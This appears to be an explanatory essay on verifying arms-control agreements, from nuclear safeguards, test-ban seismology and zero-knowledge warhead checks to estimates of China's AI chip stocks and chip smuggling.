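Seals and cameras make it harder for a state to falsify its accounts. The IAEA lists several ways a state might try, such as replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another site for an inspection. A state can't easily borrow a sealed container, and a camera may record the fuel being replaced.

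A thief at the 8,000 kg plant would therefore have to keep the loss small enough to hide in the measurement errors and also get the plutonium past the cameras. The 263 kg figure is the detection limit of bookkeeping alone, so a state could not count on taking that much undetected. The protection added by the cameras is hard to calculate because it depends on whether inspectors have anticipated the thief's route.

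Jones raises a different objection, that a government could expel the inspectors and openly seize the material. Better measurement would not solve this problem, because safeguards are designed to expose secret theft. Jones concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not have plants of this kind.

### Iraq's secret programme

Accounting can at best show that a declaration is correct, not that it is complete. This became clear in Iraq in 1991. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had not visited. The war had also interrupted a crash effort by Iraq to build a bomb from its declared fuel.

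Baker finds that these older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although each of the weapons programmes involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Iraq came close enough that alarmed governments strengthened the rules. In 1993 the IAEA began reviewing how to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some changes under its existing powers, but others needed new consent from states. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to add to its basic safeguards agreement.

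Under the Additional Protocol, a state has to declare its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, research on producing nuclear fuel and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice.

Inspectors can also use environmental sampling, which means wiping surfaces with a cloth and analysing the dust. Handling uranium or plutonium releases microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up, and a laboratory can identify the isotopes in a single particle. If a plant declares that it enriches uranium to 5 per cent and the dust contains particles enriched to 60 per cent, the declaration is probably false.

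Samples can also show when a state separated its plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so inspectors can date the separation by measuring how much has built up since. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Samples indicated that it had done so several times, but they could not show how much plutonium it had made.

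Inspectors still have to know where to take samples. They use satellite photographs, trade records and tips from national intelligence agencies, which do not have to share what they know. Checking whether a state has declared everything therefore relies partly on the kind of estimates governments were already making.

If inspectors find no sign of diversion or undeclared work anywhere in a country that has the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then inspect the declared sites less. Lyman thinks reducing these inspections is a mistake. The IAEA admits that the protocol does not guarantee that inspectors will find every secret plant, and strict accounting at declared sites makes it harder to supply such a plant with material. The argument is strongest for countries with large reprocessing or enrichment plants.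 A country with a few power reactors has much less material to divert, and inspectors can count its fuel.

### Reconstructing South Africa's programme

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, but President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal until March 1993 that some of the uranium on the list had come from bombs.

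Inspectors could weigh the uranium that South Africa showed them, but they also had to find out whether the country had made more. The highly enriched uranium came from a single pilot plant, so they used that plant's old operating records to calculate how much it could have produced.

The calculation works because enrichment does not create uranium-235. All the uranium-235 that enters the plant in natural uranium must leave in either the enriched product or the waste. Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 710 kg of uranium-235. If the waste contains 450 kg, the product should contain 260 kg, or about ten significant quantities. But if the figure for the waste is 5 per cent too high, the product contains about 22 kg more than that, almost enough for another bomb.

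South Africa's figures did not balance at first. The IAEA examined more records and interviewed former staff before it concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. This did not prove that nothing was missing. The government wanted the inspectors to succeed and let them visit any site they had reason to see, but it had destroyed many documents on bomb design before admitting to the programme.

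### Iran after the 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors.

The last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stock dates from 13 June 2025. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the stock included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the IAEA estimated the rest from Iran's reports and the plants' operating records. At 60 per cent, this uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it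 survived the strikes.

Inspectors returned to Iran in August 2025. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged site except a power station in the early stages of construction, but Iran had not let them into any of the bombed sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that satellite photographs showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The photographs could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

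On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. Inspectors went back to the undamaged Bushehr power station in June and September. In November the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that they had inspected nothing else in the previous quarter. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November they had not seen Iran's for 17 months.

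Some of the gaps are older than the strikes. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped letting inspectors into the workshops where it makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. As a result, the IAEA can't say how many centrifuges Iran has, or rule out a secret plant that uses them.

Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA replies that Iran is legally required to cooperate even if the threats continue.

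If inspectors return, they will have to measure the stock again, and the bombing will make the result harder to interpret. If they found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing uranium could contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. They would have to work out whether the strikes had destroyed it or Iran had hidden it. Records and interviews helped to settle such questions in South Africa, but *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not said what happened to its stock.

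## Why do states refuse inspection, and can a claim be checked without revealing a secret?

A state that keeps inspectors out may be hiding a violation, or it may be protecting secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. In the 1990s Iraq did both. For several years after the Gulf War it concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one. By 1996 it had no banned weapons and had suspended its programmes, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, but it went on obstructing inspectors.

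Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that almost all of Iraq's obstruction of inspectors involved sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam. The United States was then trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

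### Why rivals who both want a deal may not get one

Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspection because inspectors checking for cheating would also see things an enemy could use, such as how well a base is defended or how little ammunition is in store. This would help explain why arms control is rare, even though weapons are expensive and two rivals that arm equally gain no advantage over each other. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

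An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by attacking, or by building more weapons, than by keeping the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model, which a simplified example can illustrate. State B promises not to arm, and state A rewards it with concessions worth 10. Arming in secret would cost B 1 and have a one-in-five chance of success, and success would be worth 40. The expected gain from cheating is therefore 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. B loses the reward if its effort succeeds, because A will then see the new weapons, or if inspectors detect the effort first. If *p* is the chance that they detect an effort that has not yet succeeded, B will keep its promise when

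(0.2 + 0.8*p*) × 10 ≥ 7

So *p* must be at least 62.5 per cent. Suppose inspectors could reach an 80 per cent chance of detection before they learned enough to make an attack on B worthwhile. Any level of access that gave them a chance between 62.5 and 80 per cent would then support an agreement. But if they would learn that much by the time their chance reached 50 per cent, no level of access would work, even though both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

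If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a treaty. A would not need inspectors if its own satellites and spies had a 62.5 per cent chance of detecting a violation.

Coe and Vaynman use this last point to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars, but not armies or air forces. Outsiders could see battleships under construction, but limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscription could quickly enlarge an army. Britain refused to let inspectors in. Its navy warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while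 other countries did not know. This example does not fit the model neatly, because one of Britain's main worries was that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

In the early 1980s, during talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial secrets. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed permanent access to only one Soviet plant. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

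By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre offer the simpler explanation that states mostly give up weapons they don't greatly value. They contrast chemical weapons, which most states have renounced, with the far more destructive nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers have kept. This explains complete bans well but numerical limits less well, since START and New START restricted the most valuable weapons either side had.

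Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that inspection design matters only once both sides are open to a deal. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's latest book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement between adversaries possible.

### Missile silos and fermenters

How much inspectors have to see depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), classify weapons by two characteristics. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the military version looks different from the civilian one, comes from different factories and is deployed in different places, and when converting the civilian version would take a long time. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy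 use the technology. When integration is high, inspecting one weapon is likely to expose others or reveal commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 military technologies. Some of these changed over time, which produced 29 cases.

| | Cases | Cases with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, low integration | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
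| Easy to distinguish, high integration | 16 | 16 | Warships, tanks, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish, low integration | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| Hard to distinguish, high integration | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones |

In three of the 16 cases in the second row, the victors of a war imposed the limits on the losers. The only agreement in the bottom row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

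Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they became more distinct from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries signed the SALT agreement in 1972.

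Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that an American intelligence estimate of 1971 emphasised physical differences between the rockets rather than better cameras. The satellites and the physical differences were probably both necessary, since the analysts needed satellites to see the differences.

Satellites became harder to limit, and several rounds of talks failed. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans suspected that Soviet satellites concealed weapons. Both countries' armed forces had also come to depend on satellites for intelligence and navigation. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban could reveal so much that they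 would create "an unacceptable risk".

Biotechnology is even harder to inspect. The agents are microscopic, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The building may also contain valuable commercial processes. Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to face the same difficulties.

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

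The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it left governments to monitor one another's compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

The nature of a technology only partly explains why states refuse inspection. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same ratings as biotechnology since 1953. For both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and few military units but many civilian industries use the technology. These two characteristics therefore can't explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an extensive system of inspections while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Chemical companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see, and the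 negotiators found a compromise.

The ratings don't account for differences in quantity. An army needs tons of nerve agent, so inspectors can look for stockpiles and large amounts of particular ingredients. A state can grow a biological agent from a small sample whenever it wants, so it may never need a stockpile.

The low military value of biological weapons may also have mattered. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969 without asking anyone else to do the same, so it had less reason to insist on inspections before signing a ban.

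Governments later tried to add inspections. They negotiated over a verification protocol until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, export controls and research on defences against biological weapons. The dispute over confidentiality was a commercial form of the trade-off between transparency and security. The dispute over defensive research partly involved the same trade-off, because a visitor to a laboratory that tests vaccines might learn which diseases a country can't yet treat. Export controls concern who may buy equipment, so that dispute would have remained even if inspectors could keep every secret.

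### Three inspections or seven

The longest argument about how much inspection is enough was over nuclear tests. From the mid-1950s, fear of radioactive fallout created pressure to ban them all. Tests in the air were easy to detect from a distance, but the only signal from a well-buried underground test was the shaking of the ground.

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slide past each other. An earthquake therefore usually produces stronger surface waves, relative to the waves that travel through the earth's interior, than an explosion does. Many earthquakes also start far deeper than anyone could bury a bomb. Seismologists can use these differences to tell whether most large events are earthquakes or explosions, but with small events some of the signals may be too faint to measure.

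In the summer of 1958, scientists from the American and Soviet sides met in Geneva to work out what a system for monitoring nuclear tests could do. They proposed 170 control posts. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), these would have detected 90 per cent of underground tests down to 5 kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of events that the posts could not identify. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the Soviet side expected about 20 such events a year and the American side about 100.

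American officials at first wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. In August 1960, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again said he would accept two or three.

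Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American offer. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviets left the talks thinking the United States would accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted the figure had been eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, though President Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five.

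The table shows the chance that inspectors would visit the site of a single illegal test if they chose at random among the unidentified events.

| Inspections a year | 20 unidentified events | 100 unidentified events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 3% |
| 7 | 35% | 7% |
| 20 | 100% | 20% |

By the 1958 estimates, the disagreement over the number of unidentified events mattered more than the disagreement over the number of inspections. If the Soviet estimate of events was right, the three inspections the Soviets offered would have had a 15 per cent chance of finding a single secret test. If the American estimate was right, the seven inspections the Americans demanded would have had only a 7 per cent chance. Inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, and a state that tested repeatedly would have run a higher risk of being caught.

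Better seismology could reduce the number of unidentified events, but governments still had to decide how much risk of cheating to accept. Daley describes both three and seven inspections a year as political judgements. The State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* reports that Kuznetsov rejected the idea that the number should have any scientific basis. American science was also less neutral than it looked. After the Geneva meeting, the United States announced new data suggesting that the experts had greatly underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that this suggestion turned out to be wrong.

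Inspection could also have exposed Soviet weakness, even if there were no secret tests to find. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The Soviets also had some reason to suspect spying, since President Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to outside observers. According to Krass's SIPRI study, the Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviets regarded inspection of military activities before any disarmament as espionage.

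Both sides considered replacing some inspectors with sealed automatic seismometers ("black boxes"), which would record ground movement and little else. Khrushchev offered two or three, but Kennedy's scientists wanted many more and thought inspections would still be necessary. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reports that Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections altogether on 15 July 1963. Three weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect without inspectors, but they continued testing underground.

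### Who decides what is adequate?

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, accepted that some cheating might go undetected but thought unrestricted testing was riskier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw continued testing as the way to keep American weapons superior, so even perfect verification might not have persuaded them.

Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification*, traces disputes over verification through the test-ban talks from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. In Daley's summary, Gallagher argues that anyone can measure the limits of instruments, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some exploit real uncertainty to get the outcome they already wanted.

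The best example is decoupling, a method of cheating that scientists first described in 1959. A bomb that explodes in a large underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock much less than one packed tightly in rock. In 1966 the United States tried this in a salt deposit in Mississippi and found that the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker. With that reduction, a 5-kiloton test would look like one of about 70 tons.

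To use decoupling, however, a state would have to secretly dig the cavity in suitable rock and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. Opponents of a test ban stressed that decoupling was physically possible, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and what would happen to a government that was caught.

The argument continued after governments agreed on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996. The US Senate refused to ratify it in 1999, after a debate in which opponents repeatedly raised doubts about verification. The seismologist Lynn Sykes wrote in *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate* (2000) that opponents had been claiming for 45 years that other nations would cheat undetected.

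Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, argues against the treaty. He quotes a former director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, who warned that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it did no testing while others tested just below the limit of detection. Schneider reports that a test of under 500 tons could help a state study an important stage in how a weapon ignites. But he also quotes a former director of Los Alamos as saying that most new designs need tests of 1 to 10 kilotons. Tests of that size would be hard to hide without decoupling, so Schneider's argument about new designs depends heavily on how practical decoupling is.

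### Twenty years of shared measurements

The 1996 treaty could build on an existing monitoring system because scientists had started work on it long before governments agreed on a ban. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts from East and West, after two young Swedish researchers argued that occasional meetings were achieving nothing. The group had to design a worldwide network of seismic stations and a way to share their data. It did not have to decide whether a ban was desirable or who had cheated.

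At first the stations sent only brief summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, by telex. Console, who took part, describes three worldwide trials that relied mainly on natural earthquakes. The first, in 1984, used these summaries. The second, in 1991, added full recordings, which data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed. The third began in 1995 with a prototype of a single international centre, and was still running when the treaty opened for signature.

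The treaty added networks that detect sound in the air and the oceans and sample the air for radioactive material. Every member state receives the data from all the networks, so a government can examine the evidence itself without relying on American or Russian intelligence. Sharing the data poses little security risk, because a seismometer records ground movement and reveals almost nothing about the host country's armed forces.

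Shared data did not remove the need for inspections. The treaty allows them only once it enters into force, which it has not done because several states, including the United States, have not ratified it. American officials have recently accused China of secret tests. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* warns that when verification is contested, accusations become a source of leverage.

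### Checking a warhead behind a barrier

Checking a claim without revealing a secret is much harder when the object itself is secret. For example, the radiation that distinguishes a real stored warhead from a dummy can also reveal the warhead's design. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays whose energies show which isotopes are present, and neutrons can reveal the amount of plutonium.

One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurements and displays only a result. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices. A device might show a green light if an object contained more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium, and a red light otherwise. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together to see whether a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could both trust one.

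The warhead's owner fears that the device may secretly store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector fears that the owner may have rigged it to turn green on command. They can build several identical copies and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. But once a copy has measured a real warhead, the owner won't let the inspector take it away, since it may still hold secret data. Any sufficiently large lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass the test, even if it weren't part of a warhead.

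### The zero-knowledge protocol

In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without recording the secret. A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their protocol applies this idea to the statement that one object is the same as another.

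Suppose Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number, which is 37. She secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two bags. Bob decides which bag to empty into which cup, then counts the marbles. Both cups now hold 100, which is evidence that they held equal numbers before but doesn't reveal what that number was. If the cups had held 37 and 30, Alice could have prepared bags of 63 and 70, but Bob would have had an even chance of emptying them into the wrong cups and catching her.

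The protocol does the same with neutrons. Inspectors fire neutrons at a warhead, and detectors on the far side count how many pass through at each point. Dense or thick parts block more neutrons, so the counts form an image of the inside, which must stay secret. Before the measurement, the owner therefore loads each detector with the counts needed to bring its total to an agreed figure, such as 1,000.

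| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded in advance by the owner | 800 | 500 | 650 |
| Added by a real warhead | 200 | 500 | 350 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Added by a dummy | 200 | 620 | 350 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,120** | **1,000** |

With a real warhead, the inspector sees the same expected total everywhere, here 1,000, and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. A dummy produces an uneven pattern. Counts vary randomly, typically by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a total of 1,120 would be suspicious. The size of this variation could also reveal the secret, so the owner has to include the right amount of randomness in the counts loaded into the detectors beforehand.

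The owner might try to preload the detectors so that a dummy warhead passes. To prevent this, inspectors measure the object alongside a reference warhead they already trust, and choose at random which set of detectors to use on each. An owner who prepared one set for the real warhead and another for the dummy would have a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in a single round. That chance would fall to 1 in 32 after five rounds and about 1 in 1,000 after ten.

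Glaser and colleagues tested the idea only in computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, working with Glaser, Goldston and Francesco d'Errico, tried it by firing neutrons at arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell when two arrangements differed. Their detectors held tiny liquid droplets that turned into bubbles when neutrons struck them, and had no electronics that either side could tamper with.

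Neutron images are less effective at distinguishing isotopes of the same element, which matters because ordinary uranium can't be used as a bomb's explosive core. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian at MIT addressed this by sending high-energy X-rays through an object and onto a foil behind it. Each isotope absorbs X-rays at its own energies, so the signal from the foil depends on which isotopes the object contains. The owner keeps the make-up of the foil secret so that the inspector can't work backwards from the signal to the design. The method distinguished simple stand-ins for warheads from fakes, but neither this experiment nor the neutron one used a real warhead.

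The neutron protocol protects the secret only if the test is carried out without error. If the owner places a genuine warhead slightly out of position, the totals will not match, and the differences will reveal part of its outline. An honest owner could therefore give away secrets by accident and also appear to be cheating.

Both methods also depend on a genuine reference warhead. They show only that two objects match, so if the reference is a dummy, identical dummies will pass. Glaser and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile that the inspectors choose without warning, since a state that relies on its missiles is unlikely to arm them with fakes. The inspectors would have to keep that warhead under seal for years and get another reference for each type of warhead.

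Both methods also check only the warheads that the owner presents, so they cannot show that a declaration is complete. Researchers have proposed similar proofs of what AI chips were used for.

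## What can outsiders count in a country's AI effort?

Outsiders can count the inputs to a country's AI effort without its agreement. These inputs are chips, the machines that make them, data centres, electricity, money and staff. Chips are the best place to start, because a few companies design most of them and the largest of these companies publish their sales.

### Chips and chip factories

Analysts convert different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing each chip's top speed by that of the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

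The H100-equivalent is a crude counting rule. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which computes slowly but reads data from memory very quickly. China bought almost 1.5 million H20s. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for inference.

Legal sales are the easiest to count. ChinaTalk estimates from sellers' financial reports that China has legally imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents, and is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is between 395,000 and 570,000. Sales reports are more direct evidence than the serial numbers Allied analysts collected from German tanks, but they show only who first bought a chip. The analysts knew that the tanks they examined had belonged to the German army.

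To estimate how many chips China makes, analysts rely mostly on what the manufacturers report. To forecast future output, they can also count chip-making equipment. A few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make the most advanced machines, so their governments can find out how many China has bought. Analysts can then calculate a factory's capacity by multiplying the number of machines by what each can process, much as Allied analysts used tyre moulds to estimate the output of Panther tanks. But to work out how many usable chips the factory will make, they also need to know its yield, the share of chips that work, and companies keep that secret.

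A shortage of another component can also hold back production, as it did with the flying bomb. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, forecasts that Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could be around 1 per cent by 2028. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith, a former State Department official, cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, against 6.89 million for the United States. The high figure for Huawei is more than twice the low one, but even the high figure is less than 3 per cent of the American total.

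### How much compute does China have?

China can also use chips it has smuggled in or rents abroad, so its own production is a poor guide to its total compute. ChinaTalk added up four sources of compute, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | 90 per cent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Known cases and a simulation |
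| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Manufacturers' reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known projects and a simulation |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

For the two simulations, the analyst gave each uncertain quantity a range, had a computer pick random values from those ranges 200,000 times, and looked at the spread of the totals. The total doesn't account for chips that have burned out.

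The range for the total is probably too wide for the stated 90 per cent. Its ends are close to the sum of the four low figures and the sum of the four high ones, as would make sense if all four estimates were likely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need for the work they do with AI, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared their estimates only after they had finished, so the match is encouraging. But the second method involved even more guesswork, and the two rough estimates could have agreed by luck.

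A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second. An H100 performs about one petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and two in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, so the total equals about 1.6 million or 0.8 million H100s, depending on which the government counted. ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China is 1.8 million. The declared total is hard to check without a counting rule, as was the case with the Moscow Treaty, which didn't define the warheads it limited.

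Estimates of the American lead differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the compute it tracks at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to 1. That 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from China's smaller makers. ChinaTalk includes them all and puts China's share at 14 per cent of the world total. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1.

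*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use. It estimates that strict controls on smuggling, renting and sales would raise the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 3:1 to 17:1, depending on American policy and how fast China expands its chip production.

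### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates.

The first starts with exports. Indictments and news reports describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly smuggled or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling had been detected. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent.

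The second estimate starts with the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (usually between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypassed the dealers. This gave a central figure of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The two methods are not fully independent because they share some cases.

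A single new case can substantially change estimates of how many chips are smuggled to China. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. ChinaTalk then raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 chips to 312,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

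The Super Micro case and another involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, make up about 90 per cent of the alleged smuggling in Epoch AI's list. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes how Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the American government's request. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If it smuggled none of the chips, the total in Epoch AI's list would fall by almost 40 per cent. Epoch AI's model allows for this possibility.

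The audit worked like nuclear bookkeeping and found 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Analysts can do something similar with customs records by comparing one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

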